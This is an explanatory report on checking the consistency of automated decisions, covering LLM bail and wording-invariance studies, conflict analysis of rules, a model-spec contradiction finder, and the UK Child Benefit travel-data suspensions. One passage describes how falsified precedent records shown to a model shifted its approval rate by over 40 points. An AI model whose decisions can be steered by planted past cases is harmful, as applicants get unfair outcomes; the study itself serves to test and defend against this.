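For the monotonicity test, the researchers took 1,560 defendants' records from data the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo each defendant's sex, age, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile charges, and asked whether the court should grant bail. They prompted the model to think through the relevant factors before answering yes or no. They then made five slightly worse and five slightly better versions of each record, for example by adding a prior conviction or turning a felony into a misdemeanour.

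They ran the test at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with at least one violation | 78 (5.0%) | 21 (1.35%) |
| Of these, changes from "yes" to "no" | 7 | 1 |
| Of these, changes from "no" to "yes" | 3 | 1 |

In most violations, the model gave an undecided answer or left the matter to the judge, although the prompt forbade this. At temperature 0, it went from clearly refusing bail to clearly granting it for only three defendants. Even one such case would be unacceptable in a real court, as Fluri and colleagues argue, but the 5% figure exaggerates how often extra crimes led the model to grant bail.

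Earlier studies with this prompt asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because an extra conviction could, in principle, lower the true probability of reoffending, which would make monotonicity a soft constraint. For bail, they considered it clearly unfair to favour the defendant with the worse record.

### Tests on newer models

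Newer studies have repeated the invariance test in several forms. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) again used human-rights cases, with five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers kept the facts the same and reworded only the question of whether the right to private and family life had been violated. Between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. With 30 cases per model, that range is only four to seven changed verdicts, so the study can't show which model is the most stable.

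In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a much larger test on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, education, location and social class but keeping the facts the same. Three systems then decided whether each version deserved money, another remedy or nothing.

| System | Pairs of versions with different decisions about money | Complaints with any such difference among 36 versions |
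|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev, which outputs a probability for each remedy | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The second column of figures is higher because one stray decision among 36 is enough to count. This way of counting also contributes to an extreme result in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), where 15 models judged 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of legal language. The models saw nine variants of every question and gave both possible judgments in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. If each variant had an independent 10% chance of a stray answer, about 61% of the combinations would be inconsistent. Over 99% were, so the wording must have had a much larger effect than a 10% chance of a stray answer.

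Priest also had two language models that had not taken part in the decisions compare rewrites with the originals to check whether the facts had changed. One flagged a material change in 3.3% of these rewrites and the other in 11.7%, which shows how hard it is to verify that a change is irrelevant. But excluding the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on the audited complaints only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

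Average accuracy can hide this instability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, but for as many as 23% of questions, the same model was right with one wording and wrong with another.

The strongest models may do better. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both versions of a case in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a rate of inconsistency like those in the other studies.

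No one appears to have published a repeat of the bail test with newer models. Priest's study includes a related test, which edited 200 complaints to see whether the results moved in the right direction. One edit added a documented bank error and a loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. On a scale from 0 for no action to 2 for money, the first edit raised the average result by 0.76 to 1.17, depending on the system, and the second lowered it by 0.30 to 0.41. The results moved in the right direction on average, but the averages don't show how many individual results moved the wrong way.

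### Telling chance from contradiction

Two versions of a case can get different decisions because the wording changed or because of chance. Many models answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and Fluri and colleagues note that OpenAI's models did so even at temperature 0.

A single disagreement between two runs on the same file can't show whether the model's output varies at random or changes systematically with the wording. If a model outputs "eligible" 90% of the time whatever the wording, two runs will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In a systematic contradiction, the model might output "eligible" 90% of the time with one wording and 10% of the time with another.

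To tell them apart, the agency can run each wording n times. The clearest possible result is "eligible" on every run of one wording and "not eligible" on every run of the other. If wording made no difference, the probability that n answers of each kind would separate this cleanly is

2 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is 10% for three runs of each wording, 2.9% for four and 0.8% for five. So even a complete reversal needs at least four runs of each wording to meet the usual 5% standard.

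Smaller differences need many more runs. If the true rates of "eligible" are p and q, the number of runs of each wording that gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For rates of 90% and 60%, this is about 30 runs. For 90% and 80%, it is about 200.

An agency that wants to assess the whole system can instead rerun many files, once with new wording and once with the original wording, and compare how often each rerun disagrees with the first output. Fluri and colleagues did this in their forecasting experiments, where GPT-3.5-turbo gave substantially different forecasts for about 31% of reworded questions but only 6% of questions repeated word for word, so the wording clearly mattered. By contrast, in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), changing how a prompt requested its answers altered 4 of Jev's 90 labels on contracts,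 and repeating the prompt unchanged also altered 4. That result is no evidence that the change to the prompt had an effect, but a sample of 90 labels could easily miss a small one. By the formula above, distinguishing a 6% disagreement rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,900 files in each comparison.

Fluri and colleagues report no such repeats for the bail test, and a little randomness could have produced most of its violations. When the model refuses a defendant bail, granting it for any of the five worse records counts as a violation. If each of those five answers had a 1% chance of randomly changing to granting bail, about 5% of these defendants would show a violation (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%). The lower violation rate at temperature 0.5 is some evidence against this explanation, because a higher temperature should add noise. However, the researchers took the median of six runs at that temperature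 in the forecasting experiments, and doing something similar in the bail test would have removed much of the noise.

Randomness doesn't excuse a wrong decision, because a household that loses its payment on an unlucky run is no better off than one that loses it because of its writing style. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the model outputs "eligible" 90% of the time for every wording, a majority vote over five runs raises this to 99%. If it outputs "eligible" 90% of the time for one wording and 10% for another, voting raises the chance that the two wordings get different decisions from 82% to 98%.

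Putting every applicant's complaint in the same style may not help either. Priest had a language model rewrite all the complaints in plain, polite language before the decision, but detected no improvement in the stability of individual decisions. A likely reason is that each rewrite introduced new wording.

### What makes two decisions comparable

Two decisions are comparable if they answer the same question under the same rule, and if every relevant, or "material", difference between the cases favours the same side. *PriCL*, a framework for reasoning about privacy rulings (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2015), includes two further conditions from common law. A court has to follow only the reasoning that was necessary to the earlier decision, and generally only if a higher court made that decision. The framework also allows for judges who avoid a precedent by claiming a material difference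 without good grounds. An AI system could do the same by citing a trivial difference in its explanation.

A new fact can justify a different decision only if the rule uses it, so C3 needs a list of the facts the rule uses, such as the decision read set in the insurance example. Without that list, a new telephone number would excuse a new decision. It also matters when the agency learned of a fact. If a bank statement in April shows that the household's income in March was 2,250, the March approval was wrong, but the April refusal doesn't contradict it under C3 because the recorded facts differ.

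**A changed policy.** If the income limit falls from 2,100 to 1,850 in July, a household with 1,900 can be eligible in June and ineligible in July. These decisions pass C3 if their read sets show which version of the rule each used. A new version can also change decisions for no good reason. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether content is safe. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. But moving the policy's exceptions to a different place in the text, without changing its meaning, also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

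**Lawful discretion.** If caseworkers may pay a hardship grant whenever they consider it reasonable, two of them may lawfully reach different decisions on identical files, much as either side could win case C above. C3 is then a soft constraint. A manager might review a sample of the disagreements to see whether staff use their discretion very differently.

If a fund has money for 100 grants and pays them in order of application, the 101st household gets nothing, even if its case is identical to the 100th or stronger. A check that ignores the number of grants remaining will report a false violation. If the fund instead collects all applications and ranks them by need, monotonicity applies within the round, so giving a grant to a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one is a violation.

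*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that after a model that scores answers is replaced, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, even on identical facts. It recommends running the new model on a fixed set of earlier cases before the switch. In the benefits case, a score of 0.70 from a new model might correspond to a different error rate, so the agency would have to reconsider the cutoff in C2. C3 still applies to the eligibility decision, whichever model produced it.

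### When the earlier decision was wrong

Suppose the household's income was already 1,900 last month, but the model misread it as 2,900 and output "not eligible". This month it reads the same file again. If it now outputs the correct decision, "eligible", that decision fails C3 because it differs from the last one on the same facts, while a second "not eligible" would pass.

C3 is still useful here because it flags the conflict, and a caseworker who opens the file will find that the first decision was wrong. But if C3 were enforced automatically, for example by rerunning the model until its decision matches the record, the household would never get its payment. Enforcing precedent could also spread the mistake to other households, because a refusal at an income of 1,900 would require a refusal at any higher income, including incomes still under the limit.

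Courts can correct their own precedents. Backes and colleagues cite a count of 130 cases in which the US Supreme Court reversed itself between 1946 and 1992. An agency also needs a way to correct its precedents, such as marking a past decision as wrong and excluding it from later comparisons.

Some systems show a model similar past cases to help it decide, which can spread old errors even if no program enforces agreement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with refund and claim requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They selected 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some runs and denied on others, and gave the model three near-copies of each as past cases. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rise was 32.7 points.

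In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six runs when the three past cases had their original "deny" decisions, and in all six when the researchers changed those decisions to "approve".

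The precedent rule would support the new answer. In one past case, a customer made the same complaint about the same game, but had bought it 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. If that request had succeeded, the new one, which is much stronger, should succeed too. This reasoning is sound, so a precedent check on the six approvals would report no violation, even though the record is false.

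The effect was much smaller, at 9 points, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The researchers also detected little or no effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied. Wrong records are therefore most dangerous when the decision is close and a very similar past case is on file, which is also when an agency would most want to consult its earlier decisions.

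The facts of the past cases also affected approvals on their own. When the past cases appeared without their decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker in comparison. The precedent rule doesn't justify this, since the success of a stronger case is no reason to refuse a weaker one.

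Yao and colleagues then tested a repair: before the system shows a past case, a model decides it again from its facts. They first made a quarter of the stored decisions wrong. Random errors moved new decisions about 18 points in the wrong direction, and errors in the cases that the search ranked highest moved them about 40 points. With the repair, the shift was below 10 points in both conditions.

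The repair also added new mistakes and missed the researchers' goal of a 70% reduction on the measure they had chosen in advance. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well against random errors, leaving a shift of 2.9 points, but the shift was 16.7 points when the errors were in the highest-ranked cases.

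## Finding what is wrong when a check fails

A failed check proves that something is wrong without showing what. In a variant of the benefits case, the household's recorded income is 2,300 and the model outputs "eligible", so C1 fails. The conflict comes from these statements:

- *Record entry:* the household's income is 2,300.
- *Output:* the household is eligible.
- *Rule:* an eligible household has an income of at most 2,100.

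Suppose a clerk recorded a household's income as 2,300, the model's output lists the household as qualifying, and a rule excludes households with that income. These three statements contradict each other, but removing any one of them leaves the other two consistent. Without the record entry, the household may earn 1,900 and qualify. Without the output, it earns 2,300 and doesn't qualify. Without the rule, a household earning 2,300 may qualify. The agency therefore can't tell from logic alone whether the clerk, the model or the author of the rule made the mistake.

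### Minimal inconsistent sets

These statements form a minimal inconsistent set. Corea, Thimm and Delfmann (2021), in *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases*, give the formal definition. A set M of facts and rules is a minimal inconsistent set if

M ⊨ ⊥, and M′ ⊭ ⊥ for every M′ ⊂ M

where "⊨ ⊥" means "implies a contradiction". In words, M contradicts itself, and no smaller set inside it does.

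Under this definition, the agency has only three statements to investigate, even though the household's file may have hundreds of entries. The household's address and size, for example, aren't in the set, because the conflict would remain without them.

One file can contain several of these sets. Suppose a payslip adds an entry of 1,900 for the same month. The two incomes conflict under the rule that a household has only one total income in a month, which gives a second set. The entry of 2,300 belongs to both sets, so deleting it resolves both conflicts, while any other solution needs at least two deletions. An entry shared in this way is often the mistake, but here the payslip may show only one member's pay, and 2,300 may be the correct total for the household.

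### Sharing the blame

Companies apply the same rules to thousands of cases, and Corea and his co-authors wanted to find the rules most in need of rewriting. Their simplest measure is the total number of minimal inconsistent sets across all cases. For a single rule, they count either the cases in which it is part of a conflict or the sets that contain it. In their example, five rules produce five such sets across four cases. The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

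| Rule | Cases with a conflict involving the rule | Sets containing the rule | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| c → ¬b | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| b → x | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| x → z | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| y → ¬z | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Imagine adding the statements of a case one at a time, in random order. Each time a new minimal inconsistent set appears, the statement just added gets one unit of blame. A statement's Shapley value is its average blame over all possible orders. For a statement α in a collection K of n statements, it is

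S(α) = Σ [(b − 1)! (n − b)! / n!] × [I(B) − I(B without α)]

The sum covers every subset B of K that contains α, b is the number of statements in B, and I counts the minimal inconsistent sets.

Corea and colleagues apply this to the fact a and the rules a → b and a → ¬b. No two of these conflict, so the contradiction appears only when the third is added. Only the full set therefore contributes to the sum, with a weight of 2! × 0! / 3!, and each statement gets one third. The same calculation gives one third each to the income entry, the output "eligible" and C1.

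They then adjust the method so that facts get no blame. In a conflict with one fact and two rules, the fact's third is split equally between the rules, raising each rule's share from one third to one half. If a conflict contains only one rule, as in a, a → b and ¬b, that rule gets all the blame. The table above uses this adjusted version. The rule a → b gets one half from each of three conflicts that contain one other rule, and one quarter from each of two conflicts that contain three other rules, for a total of 2.

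The adjustment assumes that the facts of a case are correct. Corea and Thimm (2019) justify this in *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* by noting that a company can't change a customer's medical condition to make its rules consistent. The assumption is reasonable for finding badly written rules, but it hides mistakes in the record. A file that lists a household as both resident and not resident would score zero, because the conflict involves no rule.

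Some database researchers assume the opposite. *The Shapley Value of Inconsistency Measures for Functional Dependencies* (2020) takes the constraints as given and divides the blame among the facts. Under this method, the two entries for Danielle Blake in Beskales and colleagues' table of names and incomes would each get half the blame. Beskales and colleagues treat these positions as the ends of a range, from trusting the data completely and changing only the rules to trusting the rules completely and changing only the data.

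The choice of assumption decides the result in the benefits case. If the blame for any trusted statement goes in equal parts to the others, the shares are:

| Statements taken as given | Income entry | "Eligible" | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The record | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The record and the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The record and the rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

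If the agency stored the model's output as a fact and used the adjusted measure, all the blame would fall on C1, even if the model had misread the file.

Past error rates would be a better guide than these shares, which are not probabilities. Suppose audits find errors in 5% of income entries, 2% of eligibility outputs and 0.1% of rules in the checking program. If each kind of error is equally likely to cause this violation, and two errors rarely coincide, the income entry is wrong about 70% of the time, the output 28% and the rule 1%.

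Counting across cases has a similar weakness, because a rule that applies often will be part of many conflicts even if it is correct. If clerks mistype 40 incomes, C1 may appear in 40 conflicts. The counts are more informative when nearly every case has a conflict. Corea and colleagues tested their program on real process logs, using rules that another program had mined from each log. In a log of 31,509 loan applications, every case was inconsistent. This suggests that the rules are at fault, because it is unlikely that every file contained an error. In a log of 251,734 cases from another process, only 0.17% were inconsistent, and either the rules or errors in the files could have been the cause.

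### When the rules contradict each other

Corea and colleagues use two credit rules to show how rules can conflict. Under the first, platinum customers are creditworthy, and under the second, customers with a mental condition are not. The rules are compatible until a platinum customer with a mental condition applies for a loan. The minimal inconsistent set then consists of the two facts about the customer and the two rules.

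Any credit decision about this customer breaks one of the rules, so a violation doesn't show that the model made a mistake. *Active Integrity Constraints and Revision Programming* (2010) notes that no database can satisfy all its constraints if they contradict each other. Similarly, a system that reruns a model until its output passes every check would never succeed. Someone has to make a policy decision about which rule takes priority. Faulty rules may be common. Corea and Thimm cite a case study of a large insurance company in which 27% of the analysed rules contained modelling errors, though these errors were not necessarily all contradictions.

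Some contradictions appear only through a chain of rules. In a benefits office, one rule might require a hardship review for every late application, another might require a home visit for every hardship review, and a third might forbid home visits for late applications. Each pair is compatible, but no late application can satisfy all three. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (Rebmann, Kampik and colleagues, 2024) describes contradictions of this form among rules for business processes. Its program looks for *minimal correction sets*, which are sets of rules whose removal restores consistency, with no rule removed unnecessarily. By default, it deletes the set with the lowest total relevance, though users can protect particular rules. A rule's relevance depends on how closely it matches the process and how many process models contain it.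 Deleting the least relevant rules may suit best-practice advice, but a statutory rule is binding even if it is rarely relevant.

An exemption can also make published rules conflict. *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) analyses four texts for grading diabetic eye disease. Under the English definitions, certain small lesions near the centre of the retina lead to a referral if the patient's eyesight is also reduced. An exemption covers patients whose eyesight is poor for another known reason. The text doesn't state that the exemption overrides the general rule, so the same eye can qualify for both a referral and a routine rescreen. The texts also have gaps. An eye whose only abnormality is a hard exudate (a fatty deposit) gets no English retinopathy grade, because the lowest grade is for eyes with no signs of disease and the next includes exudates only alongside other signs.

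Rovai and Rovai then gave language models the texts and descriptions of eyes, including 13 that fitted no category and 27 that fitted more than one. The models could answer "none" or "several", and one prompt told them to apply the text exactly as written. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, still chose a single category for 12 of these 13 gaps and 25 of the 27 overlaps. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning, did so for none of the gaps and 6 of the overlaps. When the prompt instead told Opus 5.5 to act as an experienced grader, it chose a single category for 13 of the overlaps. An agency that receives a single category in such cases won't learn that its rules are defective.

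### VeriSpec

Rules for AI systems can contradict each other too. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a system called VeriSpec to look for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. VeriSpec examines the document itself, not the behaviour of any model. It keeps the rules in English and has a language model check them. The researchers argue that translating the rules into formal logic for a solver loses distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must".

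The researchers first extracted 405 rules. Each rule has a condition, a required behaviour, a level of authority, and any examples and exceptions that affect its meaning. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 80,000 checks, so they grouped the rules by topic into 32 sets of 5 to 26. Each set contained rules from only one level of authority, because the document already specifies that higher levels override lower ones.

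Two rules count as inconsistent if both could apply in a situation where no response satisfies both, even given the surrounding text. Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times. For every conflict it reported, it had to describe a specific situation, explain why no response would satisfy both rules, and show that nothing in the context resolved the conflict.

The 160 runs produced 17 reports, which came down to 13 candidates after the researchers merged duplicates. Two reviewers examined each candidate independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They accepted five of the 13. The researchers also tried simpler methods, with the same model and the same number of attempts:

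| Method | Conflicts reported | Conflicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by document section, justification required | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no justification required | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic, justification required (VeriSpec) | 13 | 5 |

The justification reduced false reports the most. Without it, the model often reported conflicts that an exception or example elsewhere in the document had already resolved. Grouping by topic also helped, because conflicting rules were often in different sections.

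The five accepted conflicts were:

- *Legal omissions.* The model must obey local law, and it must tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. A law might forbid it to mention the omission.
- *Translation.* A developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to read. One rule forbids comments, while another tells the model to point out false premises.
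- *Fiction.* A user asks for a fictional speech in favour of slavery. One rule requires the model to state clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong, while another tells it not to impose a view on creative work.
- *Code.* A user asks for comments on some broken code and wants only the code back. One rule tells the model not to change anything else, while another says that code should typically run.
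- *Reassurance.* A parent describes putting a child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows polite reassurance, while another forbids flattery.

The last two look weaker than the definition requires, at least in the wording Xie and colleagues quote. "Typically" allows exceptions, so returning the broken code with comments need not break either rule. In the parent's case, the model "may" follow norms of politeness but doesn't have to, so it can satisfy both rules by not offering the reassurance. The conflict over legal omissions is much harder to avoid, because the law forbids exactly what the other rule requires.

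According to Xie and colleagues, the document's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions. The study doesn't show how many conflicts VeriSpec missed. VeriSpec checked only pairs of rules, so it could miss a chain like the one about late applications. The number of candidates also reached 13 only on the fifth and last pass, so further passes might have found more.

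### Choosing a response

An agency often has to act on a case before it knows which statement is wrong. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues designed for insurance and similar work chooses among seven interventions:

| Intervention | What happens | Example for a benefits payment |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action goes ahead | No check has failed |
| Monitor | The action goes ahead under observation | There is slight doubt about a payment that the agency could recover |
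| Require evidence | The controller names the missing facts | The file has no payslip for this month |
| Escalate | Someone with the right authority reviews the case | The amount needs a supervisor's approval |
| Pause | The action waits until someone resolves a stated problem | The income limit has changed, and staff don't know which version applies |
| Deny | The controller refuses the action | The law forbids the payment, whoever approves it |
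| Roll back | Staff or software reverse the effect or compensate for it | New facts show that a completed payment was wrong |

The controller logs every decision, so logging isn't a separate option. If a case has several problems, the controller logs each one and applies the most restrictive response. Rolling back is outside that ranking because it applies to an action that has already taken effect, while the other six responses apply to proposed actions. If an action can't be reversed, staff can only look for another remedy.

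The response to a failed check depends mainly on the type of problem. Escalating an action that the law forbids would be pointless because no reviewer could approve it, and a supervisor's approval doesn't supply a missing payslip. In the typical responses that Bhadane and colleagues list, reversibility matters only when the facts and authority are in order but the assessment is still in doubt. The controller may then allow a reversible action under observation, but a person must review an irreversible one before it is taken.

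The scheme doesn't account for the harm that delay can cause. Its 42-case replay measured how many actions went to a person for review, but not how long the reviews would take. In a benefits office, withholding money can do as much harm as paying it wrongly, and that harm may be irreversible too. If a household is evicted while its payment is on hold, paying later won't restore the tenancy.

The cost formula for C2 can combine the two considerations by setting the cutoff for a review at (r + d) / (L + d). With a review cost r of 40, a harm from delay d of 800 and a loss L of 400, the cutoff is 0.70. If the agency can recover 300 of the 400 from later payments, the loss falls to 100 and the cutoff rises to 0.93, so the agency should pay in all but the most doubtful cases. If a wrong payment would cause an irreversible loss of 4,000, the cutoff falls to about 0.18.

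In the variant case, the agency can investigate some of the possible causes without contacting the household. It can compare the limit of 2,100 in its program with the current regulation, and look up which income the model used. If the model relied on a payslip for 1,900, the entry of 2,300 needs checking. If the file contains only the 2,300 entry, the model probably misread it or misapplied the limit, although the entry could still be wrong. A new payslip would help settle the matter. Until then, refusing the household would be premature, because C1 would also be violated if the decision were correct and the record wrong.

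### How automatic repair can make things worse

A program could also change one of the statements so that the check passes. Database researchers usually look for the smallest sufficient change. *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions* defines a repair as a version of the database that satisfies the constraints and differs minimally from the original. *Complexity and Approximation of Fixing Numerical Attributes in Databases Under Integrity Constraints* applies this idea to numbers, for example by lowering the number of children in a household's record to an allowed value.

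For the variant case, the smallest change to the income that would satisfy C1 is from 2,300 to 2,100, a figure that nobody ever reported. The program could instead change the output or the limit:

| Repair | If the true income is 1,900 | If the true income is 2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the recorded income to 2,100 | Right decision, wrong record | Wrong decision, wrong record |
| Change the output to "not eligible" | Wrong decision, wrong record | Right decision, right record |
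| Raise the limit to 2,300 | Right decision, wrong record and rule | Wrong decision, wrong rule |

C1 passes after any of these repairs. If the household earns 1,900 but a clerk entered 2,300, changing the output replaces the only correct statement about the household with a false one that matches the clerk's error.

Experiments on databases suggest that automatic repairs often introduce new errors. Ni, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Data Repair*, tested 12 repair algorithms on 12 datasets and found that, in the majority of cases, most of them added more errors than they removed. The usual measures, precision and recall, can hide this. Suppose a dataset has 10 wrong values, and a program rewrites 100 values, including all 10 wrong ones. If 80 of the results are right and every original error is corrected, the program has 80% precision and 100% recall. But the dataset now has 20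 wrong values, all of which were right before the repair.

Ni and colleagues still consider repair worthwhile because a well-chosen algorithm improved later analysis of the data in the vast majority of cases. They propose separate error detection to stop the program from changing correct values. However, repair can make a dataset more useful on average while making some entries worse, and a benefits office has to make the right decision for each household.

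Another approach is to choose repairs by a score. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this for labels, such as "true" or "false", that a model has assigned to statements. When two labels conflict, a program lists the consistent alternatives and chooses the one that gives the whole set of labels the highest score. A new, correct label can then overturn older wrong ones, even if it contradicts all of them. But if the score favours a common mistake, the mistake will remain.

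Automatic repair also removes the violation, which may have been the only sign of the error, so the agency should keep the original values and record what the program changed. The agency can safely automate a repair if it already knows which statement is wrong. For example, if staff have verified each household member's income and the total doesn't match, a program can recalculate the total.

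## False alarms from wrong records and wrong rules

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 eligibility decisions, and 500 of them are wrong. A consistency check flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones. That gives 300 real alarms and 380 false ones, so 44% of the 680 alarms are real.

The developers then improve the model until only 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, but they leave the check unchanged. The check now flags 60 wrong decisions and 396 right ones, so only 13% of its 456 alarms are real.

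As the model improves, real alarms become rarer because there are fewer errors to catch. False alarms don't become rarer, because the model's output is already right and the conflict comes from a mistyped income, a rule that misstates the law, or an unusual case that breaks a soft constraint.

If π is the share of decisions that are wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that the check flags, and f the share of right decisions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

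πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

To keep this at 44% after the improvement, the agency would have to reduce f from 4% to about 0.8%, mainly by correcting its records and rules. If the remaining errors are ones the check is bad at catching, s may also fall.

The check is useful even though only 13% of the decisions it flags are wrong, because the error rate is 1% across all decisions and about 0.4% among unflagged ones. A 13% chance of error justifies opening the file, but it is a weak basis for stopping a payment.

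Government agencies in Britain, Michigan and Australia acted on alarms like these. Their systems used fixed rules to match one set of records against another, and none of them checked the outputs of a machine-learned model, so their error rates don't show how often AI systems are wrong. But the same reasoning about mismatches applies. When a record conflicts with a claimant's statement, either may be wrong, and the same is true when it conflicts with a model's output.

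### Travel records and UK Child Benefit

About 6.9 million UK families receive Child Benefit, and with some exceptions they must live in the UK. HMRC, the tax authority that pays it, may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. It could therefore pay for years after a family has moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find such families. In effect, it checked the constraint

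¬(benefit in payment ∧ claimant absent from the UK for at least 12 weeks)

HMRC had no direct record of absences. The Home Office inferred them from details that airlines collect before a flight. It advised HMRC that these data couldn't prove where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then checked payroll tax records for evidence that the claimants had kept working in the UK. This check and a few others removed 606 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and immediately suspended their payments. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments.

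HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, with three changes:

- It moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff weren't available, and managers thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.
- The matches covered absences in the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

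By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. Families learned of the suspension from the same letter that asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
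| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check caused only part of the harm. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 families first, it would still have suspended 18,467 others, about 48% of whom turned out to be eligible. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in the pilot, where 39% of the suspended families were eligible.

Neither group in the table is a perfect record of who qualified. During the rollout, HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who didn't qualify. It also ended payments to people who never replied, so the ineligible group may include families who did qualify.

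HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not a program, made each decision to suspend payments. But the staff worked from the same travel data, and for most of the rollout nobody checked payroll records before suspending payments. A human decision is little protection against a bad match if the person making it has no other evidence.

### Why a missing return record doesn't show absence

The matching treated a recorded departure without a recorded return as an absence. That works only if the travel data are complete and correct, and these data had several faults:

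- *The claimant came home by another route.* The match used only flight data, so it missed returns by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. It also missed people who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. Around 800 of the suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland.
- *The claimant never left.* The data include passengers who booked a flight and didn't board it. The Detail's *Deeply troubling*, part of the investigation that exposed the problem, describes a woman whose trip to Norway never took place because the wedding she was going to had been cancelled. Another woman was in intensive care with sepsis when her flight left.
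- *The travel record belonged to someone else.* HMRC told a single parent in east Yorkshire that she had moved to Spain. She had no passport.

A missing return record is weaker evidence that a claimant has moved abroad when the data omit more of the real returns. Suppose 10,000 claimants fly abroad, 100 of them move away for good, and 9,900 come home. If the data omit 2% of the returns, 198 claimants who are at home look the same in the data as the 100 who left, so only 34% of the claimants with no recorded return have moved. If the data omit 0.1% of the returns, the figure is 91%.

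The five-year window also picked up old absences, but a long absence in 2021 doesn't show that a family lives abroad in 2025. Some matches concerned children born after the supposed absence, and checking their dates of birth would have ruled those matches out.

### How many families did HMRC wrongly suspend?

Published counts of eligible families differ by a factor of four, although all of them refer to the same 23,794 suspended claims.

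| Eligible claims | As of | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,673 (15%) | 31 October 2025 | Claims HMRC had confirmed as eligible so far, from its letter to a parliamentary committee |
| 14,994 (63%) | 30 November 2025 | Claims confirmed as eligible a month later, from a minister's written answer |
| 14,156 (59%) | April 2026 | Claims cleared by payroll records or otherwise confirmed as eligible |
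| 8,829 (37%) | April 2026 | Confirmed claims only, leaving out those cleared by payroll records |

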